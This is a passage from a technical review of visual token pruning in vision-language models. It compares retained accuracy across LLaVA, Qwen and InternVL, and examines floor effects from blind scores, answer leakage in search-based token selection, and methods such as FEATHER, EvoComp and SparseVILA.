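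| MMBench | 63.6 to 52.8 | 17.0% | 85.8 to 72.0 | 16.1% | 79.8 to 64.8 | 18.8% |
| Average of the five | 59.8 to 54.8 | 8.3% | 86.0 to 73.7 | 14.4% | 81.7 to 64.7 | 20.8% |

LLaVA-1.5, the oldest and weakest of the three models, has the smallest average loss. But the two newer models score higher with a ninth of their tokens than LLaVA-1.5 does with all of its own.

The trends also agree less across models than the paper suggests. At this ratio, random dropping beat FastV on average in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but FastV beat random dropping in InternVL3-8B. FastV lowered the POPE score from 80.1 to 51.3 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 87.5 to 69.2 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 90.3 to 88.0 in InternVL3-8B. On MIA-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions, random dropping raised InternVL3-8B's score from 72.2 to 77.9 and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 70.2 to 62.7. The paper suggests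 that pruning helps on this benchmark by giving the text more weight, but the same effect should have helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B too.

### Why a weaker model can look more robust

A model can lose only what the image gave it. Let F be its full score, B its blind score and r its floor-corrected retention. The loss as a share of the full score is then

loss = (1 − r) × (F − B) / F

On ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 68.2 in UniPruneBench, and *MMTok* reports a blind score of 63.5, so the image adds about 4.7 points. Even if pruning destroyed everything the image contributed, LLaVA's score would fall by only 7%, about half of what InternVL3-8B lost. Because of this floor effect, a model that starts near its blind score looks robust to pruning.

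After correcting for the blind score, LLaVA kept about 57% of what the image adds. InternVL3-8B's blind score is unknown. InternVL3 would have kept 62% if its blind score were also 63.5, and 43% if it were 75. The two models may have lost about the same share of what the image adds, although one's uncorrected loss is more than four times the other's.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B probably lost more. With a blind score of 63.5, it would have kept only 37%, and its blind score would have to be as low as 51 to match LLaVA's 57%. But a one-point error in LLaVA's pruned score would change that 57% by 21 percentage points.

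SEED-Bench-2-Plus is an even worse test of LLaVA-1.5, and its 3.4% loss is almost no evidence about the effect of pruning. UniPruneBench reports 27 pruned scores for it, from nine methods at three ratios, and all of them lie between 36.2 and 40.6, compared with 38.8 for the unpruned model. Random guessing among four options would score 25, so the model does better than chance, but its score hardly depends on which visual tokens are kept. It probably relies on the wording of the questions and options instead of the small print in the images.

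The same thing can happen within one family. On Math-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with figures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 9.9 to 9.3 under random dropping and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 24.3 to 9.8. The smaller model lost much less because it started much lower, and both ended with similar scores. The larger model's fall is also suspicious, since its score had already dropped to about 9 when two thirds of the tokens were gone and then stayed there. A change in how the pruned model's answers were produced or read could also explain that pattern.

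The floor effect doesn't fully explain why losses differ between model families. *OccamToken* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran DivPrune on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, keeping 11.1% of the visual tokens. ScienceQA shows the familiar contrast, with LLaVA falling from 69.5 to 68.2 and Qwen3-VL from 94.2 to 80.3. On GQA, though, both models scored 61.9 with all their tokens, and pruning lowered LLaVA to 57.8 and Qwen3-VL to 54.4.

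LLaVA's blind score on GQA is 37.7, so it kept 83% of what the image adds. For Qwen3-VL to have kept as much, its blind score would have to be below 18, which is implausible because many GQA answers are easy to guess. Qwen3-VL therefore lost more of what the image adds at the same nominal ratio. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL lost slightly less than LLaVA (6.9% versus 8.3%), so this isn't a general weakness of the newer model.

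### Withdrawing every visual token

VTW, one of the methods in UniPruneBench, gives a rough check on LLaVA's floors. It deletes all the visual tokens partway through the language model, on the theory that the text tokens already contain the necessary visual information by then. UniPruneBench reports VTW results only for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Benchmark | All tokens | VTW, 66.7% | VTW, 77.8% | VTW, 88.9% |
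|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 68.2 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 38.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 38.3 |
| MMBench | 63.6 | 21.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| MME | 48.1 | 23.3 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| OCRBench | 30.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| POPE | 80.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 9.2 |

If the ratios are averages over the model's 32 layers, VTW removed the tokens at about layers 11, 7 and 4. The paper also says that every method working inside the language model prunes at layer 2, which is hard to reconcile with scores that change with the ratio. Either way, VTW removed the tokens long before layer 24, after which Wu and colleagues found that removing them does no harm.

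At the lightest ratio, the model scored about as well on ScienceQA and MMBench as LLaVA does with no image (63.5 and 19.3), and it could read almost no text on OCRBench. Yet it retained 93% of its accuracy on ScienceQA and 95% on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, so testing only those two benchmarks could make VTW look nearly lossless.

The POPE scores look like a malfunction, because random guessing would score about 50. The model could have produced garbled text, or the scores could come from the metric, since F1 gives no credit for a correct "no". UniPruneBench used the scoring program VLMEvalKit. According to its *Quickstart*, VLMEvalKit searches the reply for "Yes" or "No" unless the user has set up a language model as a judge, so garbled text would count as wrong.

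Only a model that nearly always says "no" fits VTW's results on both MME and POPE. MME pairs each "yes" question with a "no" question, so a model that always gives the same answer earns 50 of the 200 points on each subtask, or 25 on UniPruneBench's scale. VTW's MME scores are 23.3, 24.7 and 25.0, whereas garbled text would have scored near zero. A model that always said "yes" would also get 25 on MME, but its F1 on POPE would be about 67.

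The near-zero POPE score therefore most likely reflects a model that answers "no" by default, which would have given a plain accuracy of about 50%. Still, VTW seems to do more than deprive the model of the image. In *MMTok*, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 44.6 on POPE when it never received visual tokens, so removing them partway may push the model further towards "no". The MMBench score of 50.0 at the heaviest ratio remains unexplained. If VTW removed the tokens earlier at that ratio, the model should have done worse, but its score is far above its blind score.

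UniPruneBench has a similarly odd result on the Chinese version of MMBench. DivPrune with 64 tokens scores 6.1 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas Li and colleagues report 52.3 for the same model, method and number of tokens. An error in reading the model's answers seems a more likely cause than a loss of visual information. The benchmark has a large effect on LLaVA's average. When 88.9% of visual tokens are dropped at random, leaving this benchmark out raises LLaVA's retained accuracy from 80% to 89%.

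### Equal ratios, unequal numbers of tokens

A pruning ratio of 88.9% leaves very different amounts of visual information in different models. The table combines the settings in UniPruneBench with those used by Zhu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks for the Pruned?*

| Model and setting | Tokens before pruning | Pruning ratio | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 88.9% | 64 |
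| LLaVA-NeXT | 2,880 | 88.9% | 320 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, every image resized to 1,008 by 1,008 pixels | 1,296 | 90.1% | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, UniPruneBench | 256–1,280, depending on the image | 88.9% | 28–142 |

LLaVA-1.5 uses the same number of tokens for every image. Qwen2.5-VL keeps images at roughly their original size unless the user sets other limits, and each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. A 640 by 480 pixel photograph becomes about 390 tokens, of which 43 remain after pruning. UniPruneBench may therefore have left Qwen2.5-VL with fewer tokens than LLaVA-1.5 on ordinary photographs.

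Matching the number of tokens wouldn't make the comparison fair either. In Li and colleagues' tests of DivPrune, LLaVA-1.5 scored 81.5 on POPE with 32 tokens, and LLaVA-NeXT scored 76.4 with 40. LLaVA-NeXT encodes the whole picture once and then up to four parts of it at higher resolution. A token from one of those parts covers 1/2,304 of the picture, compared with 1/576 for a LLaVA-1.5 token. If all 40 of LLaVA-NeXT's tokens came from the enlarged parts, they would cover 1.7% of the picture, while LLaVA-1.5's 32 tokens cover 5.6%. Coverage is only a rough guide because the encoder mixes information between patches, but it shows why equal token counts aren't equivalent in the two models.

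The best evidence that such settings matter comes from two papers that tested the same model. UniPruneBench and Zhu and colleagues both pruned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with FastV and DivPrune at almost the same ratio. The table gives each loss as a share of that paper's full score.

| Benchmark | FastV, UniPruneBench | FastV, Zhu and colleagues | DivPrune, UniPruneBench | DivPrune, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
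| ScienceQA | 16.9% | 3.9% | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| POPE | 20.9% | 11.1% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| MME | 37.7% | 12.7% | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| HallusionBench | 38.3% | 27.8% | 35.2% | 28.6% |

The losses in UniPruneBench are larger in every row, by a factor of up to four. These gaps between the papers are as wide as many between model families. Image size is a likely cause. Enlarging a small photograph to 1,008 by 1,008 pixels adds tokens without adding detail, so a method can delete many of the extra, redundant tokens with little loss in score. The two papers must differ in other ways too, because the unpruned model scores 89.0 on ScienceQA in one and 72.2 in the other.

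The pruning method can even change which family looks more robust. With FastV, Zhu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score fell from 85.9 to 35.5 with 64 tokens left, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 85.3 to 75.8 with 128. With DivPrune, LLaVA lost less than half a point, while Qwen lost 3.5 points. Anyone ranking families by robustness would have to specify the pruning method, image size and benchmark.

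### Design differences that could matter

Several features of the models could explain the losses that remain, but few experiments isolate any of them.

Resolution is the best-supported explanation, based on the comparison of the two papers on Qwen2.5-VL. A clean test would resize the same images to several sizes and prune the same model to the same number of tokens each time. One conjecture is that InternVL3's handling of resolution also explains why FastV barely lowered its POPE score. The model cuts a large picture into tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole, so an object can appear in the tokens twice, and one copy may survive if FastV deletes the other.

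Merging patches before the language model may contribute to Qwen's larger losses, since each token then stands for four patches, but this popular explanation can't be the whole reason. InternVL3 also combines four patches into one token, and under random dropping it lost 4.4% on POPE, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 16.1%. To measure merging's effect, someone would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in this step.

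Position encoding is the only feature that researchers have tested directly, though mainly on older models and on grounding. Chien and colleagues restored the original position numbers after pruning, and the share of the loss that this recovered varied between models. The extreme case was MiniGPT-v2, which collapsed after losing 1% of its tokens. Qwen2-VL and its successors number tokens by row and column instead of in a single sequence, which could make them more or less sensitive to errors in these numbers, but none of the comparisons here tests that. UniPruneBench shortens the list of position numbers to match the surviving tokens. If this renumbers the tokens, it could explain part of the difference between families.

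Qwen3-VL is also unusual in using DeepStack, which adds features from several depths of the image encoder to the visual tokens in the first few layers of the language model. A method that ranks tokens at layer 2 may do so before the tokens have received all their features. This could make early pruning more harmful, but the hypothesis needs to be tested by running the same model with and without the added features.

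An indirect comparison gives it little support. *When Text Matters* (September 2026) pruned visual tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. Both build on a Qwen3 language model, but only Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack. The table shows average retained accuracy over eight benchmarks at a pruning ratio of 90%, with the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B for comparison.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B |
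|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 60.9% | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| SparseVLM | 65.5% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| VisPruner | 61.1% | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| ZOO-Prune | 67.6% | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| RESTORE | 65.0% | 67.8% | 65.2% |
| The paper's own method | 82.9% | 90.7% | 86.5% |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost less under four of the six methods, including FastV, which prunes earliest inside the language model. This suggests that DeepStack does not make pruning much more harmful. The two models have different encoders and training data, though, which could hide a small effect.

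A stronger language model raises both the blind score and the full score. It is less clear whether it also helps a model use the tokens that remain after pruning. UniPruneBench compared InternVL3-1B with InternVL3-8B and concluded that larger models withstand pruning better. With DivPrune at 88.9% pruning, the smaller model kept 86.0% of its average score and the larger one 88.6%. (The 88.6% is based on a full average of 72.2, calculated from the larger model's nine scores, rather than the 70.0 printed in the paper.) In Qwen2.5-VL the order is reversed, with the 3-billion-parameter model keeping 84.9% and the 7-billion one 76.3%. On ScienceQA with random dropping, the larger Qwen also scored lower than the smaller one, 73.0 against 77.0, which a floor effect can't explain because it would only make the smaller model's loss look smaller.

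In Qwen3-VL, the larger model kept more under five of the six methods. Across the three families, then, size has no consistent effect.

Finally, a pruning method can change between model families. VisionZip and VisPruner rank tokens by the attention they receive from the encoder's summary token, but the encoders in the Qwen models have no such token. Li and colleagues had the same problem with their own method, so on Qwen3-VL they used the average attention each token receives from all the others. A method may therefore do worse on a Qwen model because its ranking signal is poorer rather than because the model depends more on the deleted tokens.

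Pruning methods can rank differently even on models from the same family. At a pruning ratio of 80%, VisPruner was the best of the five existing methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, retaining 81.5% of performance, and the worst on Qwen3-VL-4B, retaining 72.6%. The 4B model uses a smaller image encoder, whose attention may be less accurate at identifying the important patches. Pairing the same encoder with both language models would test this.

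### LLaVA-OneVision on Qwen2-VL's difficult questions

In VTC-Bench, Liao and colleagues sorted questions by whether Qwen2-VL-7B could still answer them from a shrunken picture. The benchmark also allows a comparison with LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the same questions. The table shows accuracy on the difficult group, averaged over FastV, VisionZip and PruMerge+.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL, 75% pruned | OneVision, 75% pruned | Qwen2-VL, 88.89% pruned | OneVision, 88.89% pruned |
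|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 58.3 | 57.9 | 48.1 | 53.1 |
| MMBench | 46.3 | 70.8 | 36.4 | 68.4 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 50.4 | 71.3 | 42.3 | 69.7 |
| POPE | 70.0 | 73.4 | 62.8 | 61.6 |
| MMStar | 45.0 | 47.3 | 30.0 | 43.9 |

OneVision leads by 24 points on MMBench at the lower ratio and by 32 at the higher one, but the models are close on GQA and POPE. Difficulty evidently depends on the model more in some benchmarks than in others.

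The sorting favours OneVision in the difficult group, because a question counted as difficult only if Qwen2-VL failed it, whether or not OneVision did. It favours Qwen2-VL in the simple group, where Qwen2-VL averaged 79.9 on MMStar and OneVision 66.0 with 75% of the tokens pruned.

OneVision may also have kept more tokens. It enlarges small images and uses 729 tokens for the overview alone, so at 88.89% pruning it keeps 81 of those. Qwen2-VL produces about 250 tokens for an average MMStar image and keeps 28. This difference would be consistent with the results on MMStar, where OneVision's lead grows from 2 points to 14 as pruning gets heavier, but not with those on POPE, where its small lead disappears.

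These scores give OneVision's accuracy after pruning, but they don't show how much it lost without its unpruned accuracy on the same questions. A fairer test would define a difficult group from each model's own results, score both models on all questions in either group, and report their blind and full scores too.

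## Searches for the best tokens to keep

A pruned model may misread a chart because it has too few visual tokens or because the pruning method kept the wrong ones. Comparing existing methods can't show which, since all of them might choose badly, but a search over many subsets of the same size can. If the model still answers detailed questions correctly with one of those subsets, the deleted tokens were redundant for those questions, and methods that fail at the same size are keeping the wrong tokens.

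A successful search can be read as support for three claims: that a good subset of tokens exists, that a method can find it with little compute and without knowing the answers, and that the same subset works for every question about the image. Only the third claim would make the deleted tokens redundant in general.

### A search guided by other questions

Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Prune?*, looked for one subset per image that would support many questions at once. They tested Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 E4B on 900 images, 100 from each of nine benchmarks, with 2,226 benchmark questions. To keep those questions for the final test, they had GPT-5.6-SOL look at each image and write other questions with short answers, about 34 per image. The search then runs like this:

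1. Start with no visual tokens.
2. Draw a random fifth of the image's generated questions.
3. Add each remaining token in turn and measure how probable the model finds the correct answers to the drawn questions.
4. Keep the token that gives the highest average, and return to step 2 with a new draw.
5. Stop at 30% of the tokens.

The score for one question is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer:

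f(S) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Here S is the subset, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and each p is the model's probability for one of those tokens, given the question, the subset and the earlier part of the answer. An answer with two tokens at probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The score reflects small improvements that a right-or-wrong mark would miss. The search only adds tokens to the subset, so one run yields a subset for every size up to 30%.

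Cho and colleagues report that the search takes about half an hour per image on an H100, a data-centre GPU. They timed Qwen3-VL on a document page with 945 visual tokens and 16 generated questions, four of which the search used at each step. Selecting 284 tokens took 27.9 minutes and about 913,000 separate scorings. Most images had twice as many questions, so the search probably took longer on a typical image. Nobody would prune this way in practice, and they offer the search only as a measure of how much better pruning could be.

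The search did much worse when it used all the questions at every step instead of a fifth of them. On a smaller set of 180 images, with 20% of the tokens kept, it retained 75.6% of Qwen3-VL's accuracy with all the questions, against an average of 93.4% over three runs with a fifth. The best existing pruning method retained 83.5%, so an experimenter who had tried the search only with all the questions would have concluded that existing methods were near the limit, even though a failed search doesn't show that no better subset exists.

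Cho and colleagues suggest that the full version overfits the generated questions. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the full version also scored lower on those same questions, averaging 0.679 against 0.720 for a version that drew half of them at each step. Choosing the best token at each step may lead to a poor combination. For example, if a number in the image is spread over two tokens, neither may help much without the other.

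### Scores against the full model and existing methods

On average across all 900 images, the searched subsets beat every existing method tested at each of six sizes, from 5% to 30% of the tokens. Averaged over the six sizes, Qwen3-VL scored 10.1 points higher with the searched subsets than with FLoC, its best existing method, which picks tokens that resemble as many of the others as possible. Gemma 4 scored 5.1 points higher than with its best existing method, MustDrop. Cho and colleagues tested 14 existing methods on Qwen3-VL and 13 on Gemma 4. They had to adapt many of these methods to models the methods weren't designed for, which may have weakened some.

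The advantage varied by benchmark. Cho and colleagues plot these results without listing the scores, so the table describes how the searched subsets compared with the existing methods.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA, InfographicVQA | Well ahead at every size | Clearly ahead, by less at larger sizes |
| ChartQA | Well ahead at small and moderate sizes | Clearly ahead, by less at larger sizes |
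| AI2D | Near the full model early, others catch up | Ahead, with fluctuations |
| MMStar | Ahead at some sizes | Ahead at most sizes |
| V*Bench (small objects in large photographs) | Ahead at some sizes | Mixed |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | Mixed | Mixed |
| TextVQA | Ahead at first, then overtaken by several methods | Ahead, and near the full model |
| MME | About level from moderate sizes | Behind several methods throughout |

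The search helped most on documents, infographics and charts, where existing methods lose the most accuracy. In one example, Qwen3-VL correctly answered three questions about figures in a table from a company's annual report, using 192 of the page's 962 tokens. With the same number of tokens, none of eight existing methods got more than one answer right. Cho and colleagues chose the example because it was favourable, but it fits the overall results. Much of the damage that pruning does to reading evidently comes from poor token selection.

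TextVQA is the main exception on Qwen3-VL. The search's score rose quickly at small sizes and then levelled off, while several existing methods kept improving. GPT-5.6-SOL wrote fewer questions for these images, 26 on average and only two for some, which may have left the search with too little guidance. But Gemma 4 did well on TextVQA with the same questions, so this explanation is incomplete. On MME, the methods that beat the search on Gemma 4 prune inside the language model, so they can use the benchmark question to choose tokens, and the early layers process the whole image before pruning.

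On the 180-image set, the full Qwen3-VL model averaged 72.2 over the nine benchmarks, and the searched subsets retained 96.2% of that with 20% of the tokens. Cho and colleagues don't report blind scores, which are measured without the image, but some of the nine benchmarks have high ones. If the average blind score were 30, subtracting it from each average would give a retention of 93% for the searched subsets and 72% for the best existing method. Language priors therefore can't explain the difference between the two methods.

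### How choosing tokens can leak the answer

A search that uses the correct answers to choose tokens can produce a high score even if the tokens it keeps show nothing relevant. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to a question, and each of its 576 visual tokens shifts its answer towards one or the other by a small random amount that has nothing to do with the picture. If the correct answer is "yes", the search keeps the quarter of the tokens that push hardest towards "yes", which on average push about 1.3 standard deviations in that direction. If the correct answer is "no", it keeps those that push hardest towards "no". The model then answers correctly in both cases because the search selected tokens using the answer key.

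*When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2026) uses a measure of token information that is open to this problem. To score a token at a given layer, it deletes all the other visual tokens there and records the model's probability for the first token of the correct answer. It then deletes the last visual token too and records the probability again:

information = p(correct answer, with this token only) − p(correct answer, with no visual tokens)

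Keeping only the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens at layer 10 of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised its scores by 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA. The paper infers that low-information tokens distract the model, and shows a picture of giraffes in which much of the attention goes to the grass. Distraction may well play a part, but leakage seems a likelier source of so large a gain on MME. If the gain is relative to the unpruned MME score of 1,862, the pruned model scored about 2,380, more than the 2,313 that the paper reports for the much stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Leakage would also help to explain why MME gained more than TextVQA, because the first token of an MME answer, "yes" or "no", is the whole answer.

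An experimenter could measure the leakage with a simple control that ranks the tokens by how strongly they favour a *wrong* answer and keeps the top quarter. If accuracy then fell far below the blind score, the choice of tokens would be steering the model regardless of what the picture shows.

The paper also tried a more obvious measure, the change in probability when one token is removed and all the others stay. This worked no better and often worse, because removing a single token usually had almost no effect on the probability. That is modest evidence of redundancy, since it suggests that other tokens, or the text, can make up for the loss of almost any one token.

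### How well Cho and colleagues guard against leakage

Cho and colleagues never use the benchmark questions or answers to choose tokens. Each image's subset must serve all of that image's questions, so the search can't favour "yes" for one question and "no" for the next. But the questions GPT-5.6-SOL generated were often about the same facts as the benchmark's, partly because its prompt described the benchmark and included nine sample questions about other images. When a generated question matches a benchmark question, its answer can leak into the choice of tokens.

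Cho and colleagues tested this on the 180 images in two ways. In one test, they left everything about the benchmark out of the prompt. In the other, they had a language model find the generated questions about the same visual facts as a benchmark question, removed them and ran the search again. As a control, they removed the same proportion of questions at random. The table gives Qwen3-VL's retained accuracy.

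| Questions used in the search | 5% kept | 10% kept | 20% kept | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All generated questions | 79.2% | 89.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Written without benchmark information | 74.2% | 86.1% | 92.8% | 95.9% |
| Some removed at random | 78.3% | 85.6% | 95.4% | 98.5% |
| Overlapping ones removed | 70.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Best existing method, no search | 63.0% | 73.1% | 83.5% | 90.9% |

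Withholding the benchmark information reduced performance only slightly. Removing the overlapping questions reduced it much more than removing other questions at random. With 10% of the tokens kept, removing the overlapping questions cut the search's lead over the best existing method from 16 points to 4. With 20% kept, the lead fell from 13 points to 8, and with 30% it almost vanished. Differences of a few points may be noise, because three runs of the same search at 20% ranged from 91.9% to 96.0%.

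Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Without a question about the unpaid dividend, nothing in the search favors keeping the tokens that show it. Either way, the row without overlapping questions is the best guide to how a subset does on questions that nobody anticipated. The subsets in that row still beat existing methods at moderate sizes, so a good part of those methods' losses comes from poor selection. But even with 30% of the tokens, they fall about 9% short of the full model. The true shortfall could be larger, because Cho and colleagues did not combine the two tests and some overlap may have escaped the filter.

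### Where the choice of tokens stops mattering

Poor selection can't explain every tie between a pruning method and random dropping. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* found that from about layer 20, existing methods did no better than random dropping, and the tokens they kept scored no higher on its information measure than randomly kept ones. By then almost every visual token scored close to zero, so there was little left to select. The paper defines the "information horizon" as the layer after which a model can lose all its visual tokens without harm, and this layer is deeper for tasks that involve reading.

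| Model | General benchmarks | Reading benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | About layer 15 | About layer 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About layer 20 | About layer 27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | About layer 20 | About layer 34 |

Leakage is less of a concern here because the paper located these layers by deleting every visual token, not by choosing which to keep. But visual tokens that are unnecessary by these layers may not have been redundant at the start, since their information may already have passed to the text tokens.

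The paper applies this in a method that prunes less in the early layers and then drops tokens at random in the deep ones. With an average of 64 tokens per layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised DART's retained accuracy from 83.7% to 91.5%. Deleting all the tokens late gave 91.3%, so the random choice itself contributed little. Most of the gain came from keeping 10% of the tokens in the early layers instead of 5%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with half the tokens kept on average, keeping some to the end did matter. DART scored 82.7 on TextVQA with late random dropping and 76.3 with late deletion of every token.

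### Finding good tokens cheaply

FEATHER, the method that Endo and colleagues developed after tracing FastV's failures to position bias, improves selection without any search. It prunes twice:

1. After layer 8, it keeps the visual tokens that receive the most attention from the last text token, calculated without rotary position encoding. It adds a sparse, evenly spaced sample so that no region goes missing.
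2. After layer 16, it ranks the remaining tokens by the same kind of attention and prunes more heavily, without the even sample.

FEATHER averaged 39.3 on the four grounding benchmarks at a setting that saves 64% of the computation on visual tokens and keeps only 3.3% of the tokens after layer 16. That is 26% below the unpruned model's average of 53.2, but FastV averaged only 5.9 while saving 68%. At a milder setting, FEATHER scored 52.1 on RefCOCOg, compared with 56.3 for the unpruned model and 29.5 for FastV.

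Much of the improvement came from spreading the tokens out. Keeping every second token in each direction after layer 3 raised the grounding average to 28.0. After layer 8, the even grid averaged 30.3, and selecting tokens by attention without rotary encoding averaged 27.3. Combining the two averaged 35.6, so attention helped, but only when the method also covered the whole image.

The model processes every visual token for eight layers and a smaller selection for another eight before keeping only 3.3%, so it can copy information into the text tokens first. The 3.3% figure therefore doesn't mean that a thirtieth of the visual tokens would be enough on their own. The method also chooses tokens for one question at a time, so a different description of an object would leave a different set.

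Training can also reduce the computation needed to apply a search. *EvoComp* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first uses the correct response to search for good subsets of visual tokens, then trains a small network to predict those subsets from the image and question alone. The search groups the visual tokens by the word in the language model's vocabulary that each most resembles, and keeps one token per group. It starts from 48 random subsets, keeps the 12 that make the correct response most probable, and recombines and alters them over ten rounds.

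The answer can leak into the subsets used for training, but not into the test, because the network is never given the test answers. On six benchmarks, EvoComp retained 99.3% of the original accuracy with a third of the tokens and 94.9% with a ninth, and it ran 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast on a smartphone. This is good evidence that a method can find useful subsets with little computation, but weaker evidence of how much visual detail they preserve, since in tests by Wen and colleagues LLaVA-1.5 retained 89% of its accuracy with a ninth of the tokens even when tokens were dropped at random.

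### One subset for every question

A subset of visual tokens chosen for one question can fail on the next. In *SparseVILA*, Khaki, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a search that uses both the question and the correct response. They tested it on LLaVA-1.5 with POPE, which has up to 18 questions about each image. They pruned the tokens for the first question and asked the others without restoring any. Accuracy fell substantially over successive questions.

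Cho and colleagues avoid this by searching with many questions at once, but their results depend on the number of questions. With 20% of the tokens kept, searching with a quarter of the generated questions, about nine per image, gave a retained accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 96.2% when using all 34. DocVQA and InfographicVQA were the most sensitive to the number of questions. A page of text supports far more than 34 questions, so a subset of tokens that is enough to answer most benchmark questions may still lack many of the facts on the page.

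Open-ended descriptions are a harder test because they can draw on anything in the picture. Cho and colleagues asked the models for two descriptions of each image, and GPT-5.6-Luna rated them from 0 to 5 against the original. The searched subsets beat all the pruning methods in this comparison in 106 of 108 combinations of model, benchmark and size, but still scored well below the full image. In the three runs on the 180-image set that retained an average of 93.4% of the short-answer accuracy with 20% of the tokens, descriptions averaged 2.99, against 3.69 with every token. With 30% of the tokens, the ratings were 3.14 and 3.62. The deleted tokens evidently held details that the short questions didn't cover, though some of the gap could also come from the disruption caused by removing tokens.

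If no small subset serves every question, a model can keep most of the tokens in memory and select from them again for each question. SparseVILA deletes some tokens before the first question, then uses only the most relevant of the rest while writing each answer. Khaki and colleagues compared it with six pruning methods on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, all at the same overall speedup of 1.2 times. SparseVILA scored 58.0 on DocVQA, compared with 25.3 to 48.5 for the other methods and 63.6 for the unpruned model.
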